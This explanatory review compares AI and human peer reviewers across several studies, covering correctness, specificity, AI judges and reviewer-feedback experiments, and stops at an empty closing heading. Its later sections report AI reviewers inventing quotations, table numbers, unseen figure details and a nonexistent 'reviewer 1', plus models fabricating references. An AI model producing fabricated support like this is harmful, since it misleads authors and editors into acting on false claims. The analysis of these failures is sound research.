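The 45 scientists in the *Nature*-family study by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The human criticisms came from the journals' published first-round reviews. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, leading models of late 2025. The models read the same manuscripts as the human reviewers and could also open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web except for the publisher's sites. They could raise at most five criticisms per paper and had to support each one with quotations.

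The scientists rated papers in their own fields, in three steps:

1. **Correctness:** is the main point correct and clearly stated?
2. **Significance**, only if the criticism is correct: is it significant (2), marginally significant, like a typo (1), or not significant (0)?
3. **Evidence**, only if the criticism is correct and at least marginally significant: does the reviewer support it well enough?

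After rating the criticisms, each scientist chose the paper's best and worst human reviewers. The table gives averages across papers. A criticism passes all three tests if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has sufficient evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Sufficient evidence | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
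| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. GPT-5.2 and Claude also supported their correct criticisms better than the human did. On all three tests together, GPT-5.2 outperformed the top-rated human, while Claude and Gemini were statistically indistinguishable from that reviewer.

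The design could explain part of this split. The human reviewers had no limit on length, and one of them made 72 separate points. Correcting a typo is easy to get right but counts as only marginally significant, so reviewers who list many small corrections will score high on accuracy and lower on significance. The prompt told the AI reviewers to omit these corrections. The comparison also favours the top-rated human in one way, because the scientist who chose that reviewer had just marked which criticisms were wrong.

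The scoring rule may also have penalised detail. Under the guidelines, scientists had to choose "not correct" if they had even slight doubt about any aspect of the main point. A criticism with several claims has more ways to fail this test than one with a single claim.

A higher error rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors for the authors to deal with. The scientists gave 73 "not correct" ratings to top-rated human reviewers, 58 to GPT-5.2, 73 to Claude and 80 to Gemini. The AI reviewers had higher error rates mainly because they made far fewer criticisms in total.

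Twenty-six percent of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of those that a human had also raised, and the difference was not statistically significant. The unmatched criticisms would score low on metrics such as GEM.

### Why the evidence ratings don't answer the question

It is tempting to look in this study for a link between evidence and correctness. But wrong criticisms never reached the third step, so nobody recorded how well the reviewers had supported them. Here are the ratings for GPT-5.2, including second ratings for papers that two scientists assessed:

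| | Sufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Evidence not rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 345 | 9 | 30 |
| Not correct | – | – | 58 |

The published ratings don't show how many of the 58 incorrect criticisms had sufficient evidence; it could be any number from none to all. If all 58 did, 86% of the criticisms with sufficient evidence were correct (345 of 403), and so were all nine with insufficient evidence. If none did, every criticism with sufficient evidence was correct, but only 13% of those with insufficient evidence were (9 of 67).

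Comparing the reviewers with one another doesn't show whether specific comments are more often correct, because people and models differ in much besides how much detail they give. The AI criticisms all came with quotations and long explanations. They were correct less often than those of the best human reviewers and slightly more often than those of the worst.

### How a well-documented criticism can be wrong

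Kim and colleagues sorted 260 remarks that scientists wrote about weaknesses in the AI reviews. In 37 of them, a scientist pointed out that the AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed a paper on future air pollution in China. It wrote that climate models are known to underestimate fine-particle pollution there and that the authors had not corrected for this. The comment quoted a real sentence from the paper and gave a sound general reason for concern. But the authors had made the correction, using an equation they explained over several lines of the methods section.

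This comment has a genuine anchor, states a definite problem and gives a reason. The quotation shows where the paper discusses pollution data, but it can't show that the paper never mentions a correction. To confirm that something is missing, a reviewer has to search the whole paper. Many review comments are about omissions, so an anchor is often better evidence of where a criticism applies than of whether it is correct.

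A criticism can also be factually correct but inappropriate. GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics paper didn't include enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing, but called the comment irrelevant because physicists at CERN normally keep them within the collaboration. The largest group of remarks, 54 of the 260, was about field norms like this one.

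AI criticisms could also be long without being specific. Another 24 remarks described them as vague, wordy or lacking a clear recommendation, even though the prompt required quotations and explanations for every criticism.

### Can an AI judge tell detail from truth?

Expert checking is slow, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, which uses an AI judge to apply the same three tests to new AI reviews of 78 of the papers. It measures precision, the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that pass all three tests, and recall, the share of the best human criticisms that the AI reviewer also raises.

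The AI judges tested agreed with a scientist on correctness about as often as two scientists agreed with each other. But most criticisms are correct, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the judges can recognize incorrect ones. Among the 908 criticisms that two scientists rated, the published figures imply that both rated 743 correct and 36 incorrect. A judge based on GPT-5.4 rated 13 of those 36 correct.

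Kim and colleagues read all 13 and found that precise technical language had often persuaded the judge. In one case, Gemini claimed that a paper's method was mathematically impossible and named a real statistical problem. The method dealt with that problem, but the judge accepted the claim.

They also argue that the judge was too lenient on AI reviewers and too strict on human ones. Ten of the 13 criticisms it wrongly accepted came from AI reviewers, and 29 of the 41 it wrongly rejected came from people. These counts are less striking once we know how many criticisms each group wrote:

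| Judge's mistake | AI-written criticisms | Human-written criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, though both scientists rejected it | 10 of 25 (40%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Rejected, though both scientists accepted it | 12 of 273 (4%) | 29 of 470 (6%) |

Differences this small could easily be chance. The better evidence that detail misled the judge is its written reasoning in individual cases.

Some of the human criticisms that the judge wrongly rejected also show that experts read loose wording generously. One reviewer wrote that several figures "are not referred to in the main text". The judge rejected this because the authors cite every main figure. Both scientists accepted it, apparently taking the reviewer to mean that the authors don't properly discuss the figures. If experts read imprecise comments this generously, vague comments will look more accurate than their literal wording is.

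The benchmark's judge also passed a much larger share of some reviewers' criticisms than the scientists had. It passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists had passed 60%. The figures were 75% and 53% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53% and 50% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Trust in technical detail explains at most part of the difference, because the models wrote new reviews for the benchmark and the judge's instructions set a low bar for significance. Still, the newer GPT-5.4's precision of 94% doesn't mean that experts would approve 94% of its criticisms.

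### Vague reviews in 2024

Older models wrote much more generic reviews, so they can be used to test the opposite style. Du and colleagues had 40 natural language processing researchers label deficient sentences in reviews. The researchers marked 13.97% of sentences by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude Opus as deficient, compared with 6.27% of sentences by human reviewers.

This doesn't show that vague comments are more often false, because a sentence could be deficient without being false. The definition covered factual errors, but also sentences that lacked constructive feedback, made overly subjective judgments or criticised a paper without evidence. One example is "This work misses some related work", which may well be true.

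The types of deficiency are more informative. Du and colleagues report each type as a share of all deficient sentences. Since the models had more than twice the rate of deficient sentences, it is fairer to convert these shares into rates per 1,000 sentences of review:

| Fault | Share of deficient sentences, human | Share of deficient sentences, AI | Per 1,000 sentences, human | Per 1,000 sentences, AI |
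|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 22.9% | 9.9% | 14 | 14 |
| Overlooked something in the paper | 19.6% | 5.8% | 12 | 8 |
| Made an inexpert statement | 18.2% | 6.7% | 11 | 9 |
| Asked for something out of scope | 4.4% | 30.5% | 3 | 43 |
| Gave a superficial comment | 2.7% | 9.4% | 2 | 13 |

Du and colleagues say that the models made far fewer inexpert statements than people did because their comments were vague. A superficial comment rarely makes an expert claim that could be wrong. That explanation is plausible, but the difference nearly disappears when the statements are counted per sentence. The models also misunderstood papers about as often as people did, so being generic didn't prevent that mistake.

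In one clear case, the models did avoid errors by being vague. They made no mistakes about references, such as citing an invalid one, because they didn't point to any specific work. A reviewer who asks only for "more related work" avoids the risk of being wrong about a particular study.

The labels also suggest that generic criticisms are right or wrong largely by luck. In AI reviews, 17.7% of sentences about accepted papers were deficient, compared with 10.1% for rejected papers. Human reviews showed the opposite pattern, with 5.3% for accepted papers and 7.4% for rejected ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the models made similar complaints about every paper, so more of the complaints were wrong when the paper was good. The AI sample had only 20 papers, so a few unusual ones could have produced the difference.

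### Comparing AI reviews with right and wrong human opinions

Deng and colleagues tried to measure correctness on a larger scale, without hiring experts to check each comment. Their benchmark, CoCoReviewBench, draws on human reviews of 3,900 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. When a paper's authors or another reviewer disputed an opinion, a language model used the meta-review to decide who was right. The opinions that survived became the references. GPT-5-Mini then scored each AI review from 1 to 5 on how well it agreed with the references on the same topic. They call this score correctness, although it measures agreement with human opinions.

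The same judge scored grounding and verifiability. The table gives four of the 18 models, with each score relative to that of human reviewers:

| Model | Correctness | Grounding | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +0.36 | +0.92 | +0.78 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | −0.08 | −0.52 | −0.31 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | −0.17 | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| SEA-E-7B | −0.53 | −1.62 | −1.11 |

Across all 18 models, correctness has a correlation of 0.85 with grounding and 0.81 with verifiability, calculated from the published scores. These correlations relate specificity to a kind of correctness, but across models rather than individual comments. A more capable model may write more precisely and also make fewer mistakes, even if its precise comments are no more accurate than its vague ones. Without the four strong closed models and SEA-E-7B, the weakest model, the correlations fall to 0.55 and 0.35. Between DeepReviewer-14B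 and OpenReviewer-8B, the model with much better grounding and verifiability has the lower correctness score.

When Deng and colleagues also compared the AI reviews with the human opinions they had removed as wrong, the gap between AI and human reviewers became much smaller. They conclude that AI reviewers may reproduce human mistakes, such as overlooking the same detail in a paper. If so, two reviewers who make the same precise criticism may both be wrong.

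The labels behind this result are not very reliable. PhD students checked a sample and found that decisions about disputes between reviewers and authors were 67% accurate overall and 50% accurate for rejected papers. The method may also be less likely to remove vague comments, because it removes an opinion only if someone explicitly disputes it. An author can contradict "Table 2 has only two baselines" more easily than "the evaluation could be stronger". Most of the disputes that Deng and colleagues found were about experiments, methods and comparisons, where reviewers tend to make checkable claims.

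### Asking for evidence instead of asserting an error

*PaperCritic*, which introduces a model trained to find problems that threaten a paper's main claims, reports the results closest to a comment-level test. It used GPT-5.4 to label 23,215 review points on ICLR papers, and counted a point as sound only if its premises were correct according to the paper or knowledge of the field. GPT-5.4 marked 26% of the points as unsound and 19% as uncertain, so 45% did not count as sound.

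The published shares imply that about 58% of the human points failed, compared with 23% of GPT-5.2's. The scientists found the reverse when they compared GPT-5.2 with top-rated human reviewers. The two studies covered different fields and used different definitions, and the judge in *PaperCritic* comes from the same model family as the AI reviewer it rated higher. However, on 226 points from seven papers, the judge's soundness scores matched those of three researchers about as well as the researchers' scores matched one another.

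The trained model developed a few habits of phrasing, which the project compared with the soundness of its points:

| Pattern | Share of the model's points | Difference in share sound, with the pattern versus without |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "can you" | 71.9% | +15.5 percentage points |
| Contains "but it is unclear that" | 41.9% | +10.8 |
| Reports inconsistent notation or equations | 9.5% | −25.1 |

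In one "can you" point, the reviewer asked the authors for evidence that certain altered images belonged to the region their theory described. The request is quite specific, but it doesn't claim that the theory is false, so the authors can't refute it by showing that the theory is true.

By contrast, in one comment about notation, the reviewer claimed that an equation was wrong and proposed a correction identical to the original. The comment named a definition and included the equation, so it would look well grounded to someone who skimmed it. The claim was false, even though it was definite and anyone could check it.

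These examples suggest separating how specific a comment is from how much it asserts. "Can you report results for gradient-boosted trees in Table 2?" is as specific as "Table 2 is misleading because gradient-boosted trees would win", but it is much harder to get wrong. A study that measures only specificity would miss this difference. The comparison doesn't prove that phrasing causes the gap, because the model may have used "can you" for different kinds of problem.

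Matching specific human criticisms did not guarantee soundness either. Training partly rewarded the model for raising the same concerns as good reference points, at least as specifically. When the project removed the soundness check from the reward, the new model covered about as many reference points as before (53% versus 51%), but the share of its own points that were both sound and important fell from 47% to 13%.

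### A study that could settle the matter

The easiest direct test would reuse the scientists' correctness ratings of all 2,960 criticisms, about 1,900 of which people wrote. Someone could score the human criticisms for specificity without seeing those ratings, then check whether the more specific ones were more often rated correct. This test would leave out the AI criticisms because their fixed format makes them all look detailed.

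Suppose 85% of vague comments and 90% of specific ones are correct. A study would need about 680 comments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if comments on the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. There may be enough human criticisms for this, provided they divide fairly evenly between specific and vague.

This shortcut has one serious weakness. The scientists' question combined being correct with being clearly stated, so an unclear comment could fail even if it contained no error. A new study would need to change several things:

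- Experts would choose between "true", "false" and "too vague to check". The results would show how much the answer changes when the vague comments count as correct, count as incorrect or drop out.
- They would rate the evidence for every comment, including the false ones.
- They would judge the central criticism separately from each supporting detail. A reviewer who correctly reports a missing baseline but gives the wrong table number has made a smaller mistake than one who invents the omission.
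- The analysis would compare comments by the same reviewer on the same paper, so that careful reviewers could not create the whole effect. It would also separate requests from assertions, and typos from criticisms of the methods.

Even this would not show what happens when an editor asks for more detail. An experiment could test that by having reviewers list a paper's flaws and write up each one twice, once in a plain sentence and once with an anchor, a reason and a proposed change. Each expert would rate only one version, chosen at random. Because both versions describe the same flaw, any difference in the ratings would come from how the reviewer described it.

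If the central criticisms were correct equally often in both versions and only some details were wrong, asking for detail would do little harm, since authors can usually correct a wrong table number themselves. If experts accepted more central criticisms in the detailed version, the detail might have clarified real flaws or made false criticisms more convincing. To distinguish these, the experiment should include some criticisms that the researchers know to be false.

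## Do authors find specific and actionable comments more useful?

A correct comment does little for authors who can't work out what it asks of them. Reviewer guidelines therefore assume that specific, actionable comments are more useful. The assumption is hard to test because "useful" can mean at least four things:

1. An annotator with no stake in the paper rates the comment as helpful.
2. The paper's author rates it as helpful.
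3. The author acts on it.
4. The paper gets better as a result.

The Table 2 comment, which asks for gradient-boosted trees, could easily pass some of these tests and fail others. An annotator might give it top marks because the request is clear. The authors might find it annoying because they tried trees months ago and left them out for lack of space. They might add the trees anyway to please the reviewer, and readers might learn nothing from the new row. A vague doubt about the whole evaluation could get low marks from the annotator and lead to no change before the deadline, but result in a much better paper a year later.

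### Why RevUtil's helpfulness scale can't settle the question

Actionability and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.82 in RevUtil's human ratings. But Sadallah and colleagues told annotators that helpfulness was an aggregation of the other three scales, including actionability, so a high correlation was guaranteed if the annotators followed instructions.

Suppose an annotator averages the other three scores, and those scores are equally spread out and correlate at 0.5 with one another. The average then correlates at √((1 + 2 × 0.5)/3) = 0.82 with each of them. Averaging alone could therefore produce the same figure, even if no author ever benefited from an actionable comment.

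An independent check would need different people to rate helpfulness without seeing the other definitions, and it would still measure only what annotators think authors want.

### The ICLR 2025 experiment

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised experiment in which an AI system prompted reviewers to improve vague comments. The system's instructions describe a good comment much as RevUtil does, as one that names the section, table or figure, states the problem, explains why it matters and gives an example of a fix. The vast majority of the system's suggestions were about vagueness, but it could also point out questions the paper already answered and ask reviewers to rephrase unprofessional remarks.

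Before reviewing began, the team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be selected for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth checked them against the paper and removed nitpicks, and a fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then blocked suggestions that only praised the reviewer or repeated the comment. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and the authors never saw it.

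Of the 22,467 selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The system found nothing to improve in 2,692, and its suggestions for the other 829 failed the tests. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback (5,031), compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 control reviews.

That comparison leaves out the selected reviews that got no feedback, most of which the system had classified as already good. If reviewers had revised none of those, the revision rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group. The feedback led some reviewers to revise, but nearly three-quarters of those who received it did not.

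To find out whether the revisions were improvements, two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose only pairs in which the reviewer had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them, so the 89% may not hold for everyone who received suggestions, or even for everyone who revised their review.

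Later accounts describe this result differently. Sadallah and colleagues write that paper authors preferred the revised feedback in 89% of cases, but the judges were the two researchers. In a post on the conference's blog, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar correctly describe the judges as machine learning researchers but don't mention how the pairs were chosen. The result is easy to confuse with another, because 89% is also the share of revising reviewers who adopted at least one suggestion, as measured by a language model that compared the versions.

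The preference test is evidence about the first meaning of "useful". Length may explain part of the result, because reviewers who revised after receiving feedback added 80 words on average, and padding alone can raise people's ratings.

The published examples show how much revisions can differ. One reviewer had complained that three theorems rely on a strong assumption. After the prompt, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that go beyond that assumption, pointed to an appendix in one of them and suggested how the authors could extend their discussion. Another reviewer had complained that a method was tested only on image classification. The system gave a sample question about adapting the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted it in word for word. Both comments became more actionable, but only the first reviewer contributed new knowledge.

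### Longer rebuttals, similar decisions

The experiment also measured what happened after the authors received their reviews:

| Outcome | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of a review before the rebuttal period | 21 words | 7 words |
| Average length of the authors' rebuttal | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's reply | 116 words | 110 words |
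| Reviewers who changed a score during the rebuttal period | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The difference in acceptance is not statistically significant. For that comparison, the feedback group includes every paper with at least one selected review. The differences in length are significant, and because the assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that the feedback caused them.

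The longer rebuttals are harder to interpret. Thakkar and colleagues conclude that authors were better able to address their reviewers' concerns, and that both sides were more engaged and satisfied. That is plausible, but they didn't ask the authors. Rebuttals also get longer when reviewers ask for more. An author who writes 48 more words may be answering a clear question they welcomed or defending the paper against an unnecessary one.

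Similar acceptance rates don't show that the feedback failed, because clearer criticism can help authors fix a paper but can also help an area chair see why it should be rejected.

### What authors said at AAAI-26

The organisers of the AAAI-26 pilot of AI reviews asked authors for their opinions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

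The survey received 5,834 responses, 3,825 about human reviews and 2,009 about AI reviews. Only 575 of the responses about AI reviews came from authors, or about one for every 40 papers. The rest came from reviewers and the people supervising them. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about AI reviews may have been more likely to answer.

Respondents also rated individual AI and human reviews on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better on six:

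| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors accurately | 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |
| Making technical errors | −0.22 |
| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |

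A negative number means that AI reviews did worse. The table omits one criterion, for which the paper's text gives no figure. Respondents thought that the AI reviews were better at finding technical errors in papers but also contained more technical errors themselves. A reviewer who checks more equations has more chances both to find errors and to make them.

In 320 written comments on the pilot, the most common praise was that the AI reviews turned criticisms into actionable revisions. The most common complaint was that they judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Excessive length was also among the five most common criticisms, although the questionnaire had no item about it.

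These comments suggest that authors value actionable advice but don't want too much of it. A review with thirty small requests can be tiring because the authors have to work out which few matter, but a scorer that reads one comment at a time can't detect this and could give every request a 5 for actionability.

The survey doesn't isolate the effect of specificity, because AI and human reviews differ in many other ways. For example, the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, while a human reviewer may have just recommended rejection. The survey also reached authors either with a rejection or at the start of the rebuttal period, before most had much chance to use the advice.

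The older survey by Liang and colleagues suggests that feedback can be helpful without being especially specific. Only 31.3% of the researchers surveyed thought GPT-4's comments were at least as specific as those of many human reviewers, but 57.4% found them helpful. So at least 26% found the comments helpful without rating them that specific.

### Ranking comments by what authors did

What authors do may be better evidence than what they say. RMR-75K, the dataset behind RbtAct, links 75,542 comments on 4,825 ICLR 2024 papers to the parts of the rebuttals that answer them. After splitting the reviews into comments, Wu and colleagues built it in two steps:

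1. They matched each comment to a passage in the rebuttal. A program first used explicit links, such as the label "W1" or a quotation from the review, and a language model then matched passages by meaning. Each comment and each passage could appear in only one pair.
2. GPT-5 sorted the replies into five categories according to how far the authors had gone towards making a change.

Here are the categories from highest to lowest, with invented replies to the Table 2 comment:

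| Category | Example of a reply |
|---|---|
| Concrete revision performed | "We trained gradient-boosted trees on the same years and added them to Table 2." |
| Specific revision plan | "We will add gradient-boosted trees to Table 2 in the final version." |
| Vague commitment to revise | "We will strengthen the comparison." |
| Defence without change | "Our two baselines are standard for this task, so we have kept the table as it is." |
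| Deflection or reframing | "Our main contribution is the theory, not the accuracy of the forecasts." |

The labels are fairly reliable. On 944 comments that two people matched by hand, the automatic matching had an F1 of 0.91. GPT-5's categories agreed with the final human labels 89% of the time.

However, the dataset leaves out comments without a plausible reply. Some of these are matching failures, but the authors ignored others, which is arguably the clearest sign that a comment had no effect. The one-to-one rule also excludes some comments that were answered. If authors answer two reviewers' requests for baselines in one paragraph, only one of the requests can be matched to it.

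### Why acting on a comment doesn't prove it was useful

Authors write rebuttals to get their papers accepted. If a reviewer asks for a pointless experiment, authors may find it easier to run it than to argue, especially if the reviewer might then raise the score. Authors can also promise a change and never make it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rebuttals can contain strategic promises and that they don't show what authors did in the long term.

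Easy requests also have an advantage. Authors can correct a typo in seconds but may need months to collect data from a second country. During a short rebuttal period, they can offer at most a specific plan for collecting the data, so the typo ranks higher. If a reviewer lists ten typos and one serious flaw in the method, the authors may correct all the typos and defend the method. A simple count would then include ten useful comments from that reviewer but exclude the most important one.

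A defence is also hard to interpret. The forecasting paper has no Table 9, so its authors would defend themselves against the Table 9 comment by pointing that out. The low category would then reflect a real error in the comment that someone reading only the comment would miss. But authors may also defend themselves against a correct criticism that they can't fix, such as that their algorithm already appeared in a 2019 paper.

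When Wu and colleagues use the categories to train a model, they compare only comments on the same paper and the same broad topic, such as experiments or writing. This prevents a comment about a typo from being compared with one about a missing experiment. The comments they compare can still require very different amounts of work, because one request about experiments may take an hour and another may take a year.

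These categories could still test RevUtil's scales better than its own helpfulness ratings do. A researcher could score the comments in RMR-75K for actionability and grounding, then check whether the higher-scoring ones led to more revisions. The researcher would have to compare requests of similar difficulty and importance, because otherwise the results might show only that reviewers describe small problems more precisely than large ones.

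### When nothing depends on pleasing a reviewer

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how authors respond to feedback from a source with no say over acceptance. In the summer of 2024, the researchers emailed authors AI feedback on 15,542 papers from the preprint site arXiv. They sent nothing for another 15,478 papers.

Over the following month, the feedback emails led to roughly one extra revised version for every 200 papers, a 12.55% increase from the usual rate of about four per 100.

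Many authors may not have opened the email, so the effect on those who read the feedback could be larger. But even an email without advice might have reminded some people to update their papers. Wang and colleagues found signs of more substantive revisions but little difference in surface edits, though they describe this analysis as exploratory. They didn't compare specific feedback with vague feedback, or measure whether the revised papers were better.

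The small effect is a reason to be careful with rebuttal data. Authors answer nearly every serious criticism from a reviewer who can influence the decision, but may not read similar advice sent by email.

### Evidence from student writing

Education researchers have studied more directly whether a comment's features affect revision. In *The nature of feedback*, Nelson and Schunn (2008) examined 1,073 pieces of feedback students gave on one another's writing. They recorded whether each piece located the problem, explained it or offered a solution, among other features, and whether the writer acted on the feedback.

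Nelson and Schunn also tested whether a comment's features affected revision by helping the writer understand the comment or by making the writer agree with it more. Only understanding was a significant link. Writers understood feedback better when it gave the location of the problem, offered a solution or summarised the work, and less well when it explained the problem.

The results for location and solutions support measuring grounding and actionability. The result for explanations fits poorly with RevUtil's verifiability score, which is higher for comments with fuller reasons. But these results are correlations, and students may mostly write explanations for problems that are hard to understand. Researchers who disagree with a reviewer may also need reasons more than students do.

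A larger follow-up covered more than 7,500 comments from 351 reviewers to 189 student authors. It recorded the quality of each revision separately from whether the student had acted on the comment. This separates the third and fourth meanings of "useful", which rebuttals can't do. A student who follows a bad suggestion exactly may make the essay worse.

Yang and Schunn (2026) cite several meta-analyses showing that students who receive peer feedback write better than those who receive none. They also note that the learning benefits vary widely between courses, assignments and types of feedback. Comparing feedback with no feedback doesn't show how much specific comments add over vague ones.

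For research papers, the ICLR 2025 experiment could still provide part of the answer. Its organisers know which papers had all of their reviews selected for feedback and which had none. Experts who don't know which group each paper was in could compare its submitted and final versions and judge how much it improved. The difference between the groups might be small, since most reviewers ignored the prompts, but the comparison would measure improvement in the papers instead of people's opinions of the reviews.

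## Can invented quotes, line numbers and fixes earn a high score?

Authors can waste days on a clear, detailed request that rests on a misreading of the paper. A scorer that doesn't check comments against the paper can't distinguish such a request from a good one.

To see how far this can go, suppose the forecasting paper's method uses only past demand and the calendar. Line 212 reads, "Unlike earlier models, our method never needs temperature readings from local weather stations." A reviewer then writes this, which we can call the temperature comment:

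> "Line 212 reads, 'Unlike earlier models, our method needs temperature readings from local weather stations.' Table 7 shows the error doubling without them, so the method will fail where stations are rare. Please retrain it without temperature, on the same years, with the same settings and random seed, and add the error to Table 7."

The reviewer dropped the word "never" from the quotation. The paper has only four tables, so Table 7 doesn't exist. The experiment is easy to run but pointless. The model has no temperature input to remove, so the authors would train the same model again and get the same numbers.

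Here are the marks the comment could earn from someone who reads only the comment:

| Published scale | Possible mark | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| RevUtil, actionability | 5 | An explicit request with the years, settings and seed |
| RevUtil, grounding and specificity | 5 | A line number, a table number and a definite problem |
| RevUtil, verifiability | 4 or 5 | A quotation, a reported result and a reason |
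| RevUtil, helpfulness | 4 or 5 | A serious weakness with a detailed suggestion |
| RbtAct, actionability | 4 | A full plan that lacks only the result that would settle the issue |

These marks come from applying the definitions by hand. They show what the scales allow and don't predict what a particular scorer would give. On RbtAct's groundedness scale, the comment should get a 1 because the raters can check the paper.

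An honest reviewer who wasn't sure could have asked, "Does the method need temperature readings?" Sadallah and colleagues exempt such questions from the verifiability scale, and this one would probably score lower on grounding than the temperature comment.

### Four ways for a detailed comment to be false

| Failure | Example | What the forecasting paper contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented anchor | "Table 7 shows the error doubling." | Four tables |
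| Irrelevant anchor | "Table 2 shows that the method is too slow for daily use." | A Table 2 that reports accuracy, not running time |
| False omission | "The authors never say which years their data cover." | A list of the years in Appendix B |
| Needless fix | "Retrain the model without temperature." | A model with no temperature input |

The temperature comment combines an invented anchor with a needless fix. A false claim that something is missing can be harder to notice because the reviewer may not need an anchor. RevUtil also counts a remark that only says something is missing as a fact, so the one RevUtil scale that checks for support would not apply to the comment about the years.

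### Documented cases

Deng and colleagues gave 18 AI reviewers only the text of each paper, yet all of them sometimes criticised the figures. DeepReviewer-14B complained that Figure 8 lacked clear axis labels and scaling information. Qwen3-32B wrote that the qualitative analysis in Figures 2 and 3 lacked diverse examples. Gemini 3 Pro objected to a caption that mentioned a z-axis and questioned whether this fitted the paper's 2D plots.

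DeepReviewer's comment is worse than Gemini's. A model that reads only text can still read captions, so Gemini may have noticed a real inconsistency in the wording. But DeepReviewer couldn't judge the clarity of labels it had never seen, so if Figure 8 does have poor labels, the criticism is correct by luck. Deng and colleagues suggest that poorly filtered training data could be the cause. Human reviewers often criticise figures, and a model trained on their reviews can learn to do the same even if it can't see the figures.

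Such comments were rare, at fewer than 0.05 per paper for each model, or less than one for every 20 papers.

AI reviewers can also invent support from outside the paper. *ReviewGrounder* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a DeepReviewer review that backs up its criticisms with phrases like "As reviewer 1 correctly pointed out", even though it was a standalone review and there was no reviewer 1.

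Human reviewers make similar mistakes. In one case from Deng and colleagues, a reviewer confidently dismissed a paper's theorems as following from standard techniques in specific earlier works. The authors replied that the results did not appear in the existing literature, and the meta-review accepted that the method was new.

### How common are invented details?

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim in a review as hallucinated if the reviewed paper contradicts it or doesn't support it. The team checked 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024 by hand and found 20 such errors, or about one for every 58 reviews. They describe these as reviewers' errors, so the figure isn't an error rate for AI reviews.

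Deng and colleagues' automatic method found wrong opinions in 36.76% of human reviews from disputes between reviewers and authors. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, because authors also dispute matters of judgment, such as whether an idea is new. The method's decisions about these disputes were also unreliable.

The published rates for invented references are higher, but they come from other kinds of text. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study in which Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Both models are long out of date, and a current AI reviewer with a search tool may invent far fewer.

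Expert readers can't be relied on to catch invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Each paper had passed three to five reviewers. If reviewers miss invented citations in papers, authors and area chairs may miss invented references in reviews too.

### Matching quotations

The easiest check is to search the paper for the quoted words. An exact search catches the missing "never" in the temperature comment. It also rejects many genuine quotations, because software that extracts text from a PDF can split hyphenated words, run words together, mix up two columns or insert a footnote into the middle of a sentence.

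An approximate search tolerates small differences, but the most harmful misquotations are also small. Suppose a program requires 90% of the words in the original sentence to match:

| Quotation | Words that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's misquotation, without "never" | 12 of 13 (92%) | Passes |
| An honest quotation, when extraction has produced "tempera- ture" and "localweather" | 10 of 13 (77%) | Fails |

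Comparing characters instead of words would accept the honest quotation, but the misquotation would still pass, because it lacks only 6 of the sentence's 95 characters. A better program would find the closest passage and check what differs. It should reject a quotation that omits a "never" or "not", or changes a number, however well the rest matches.

The same approach works for references, as long as the title, authors and year all match a single database record. Checking only the authors isn't enough, because *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* notes that invented references often combine real authors with fictitious titles. The check would wrongly fail a genuine reference missing from the database, such as a very recent preprint.

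Quotation matching can also show that a reviewer is not at fault. Lin and colleagues found that their error detector raised false alarms when reviewers quoted exaggerated claims from the paper. Searching the paper for the quoted words would show that the exaggeration came from the paper, not the reviewer.

A perfect match shows only that the quoted words are in the paper. The reviewer may have quoted half a sentence, or a view that the authors later reject.

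### Looking up tables, sections and lines

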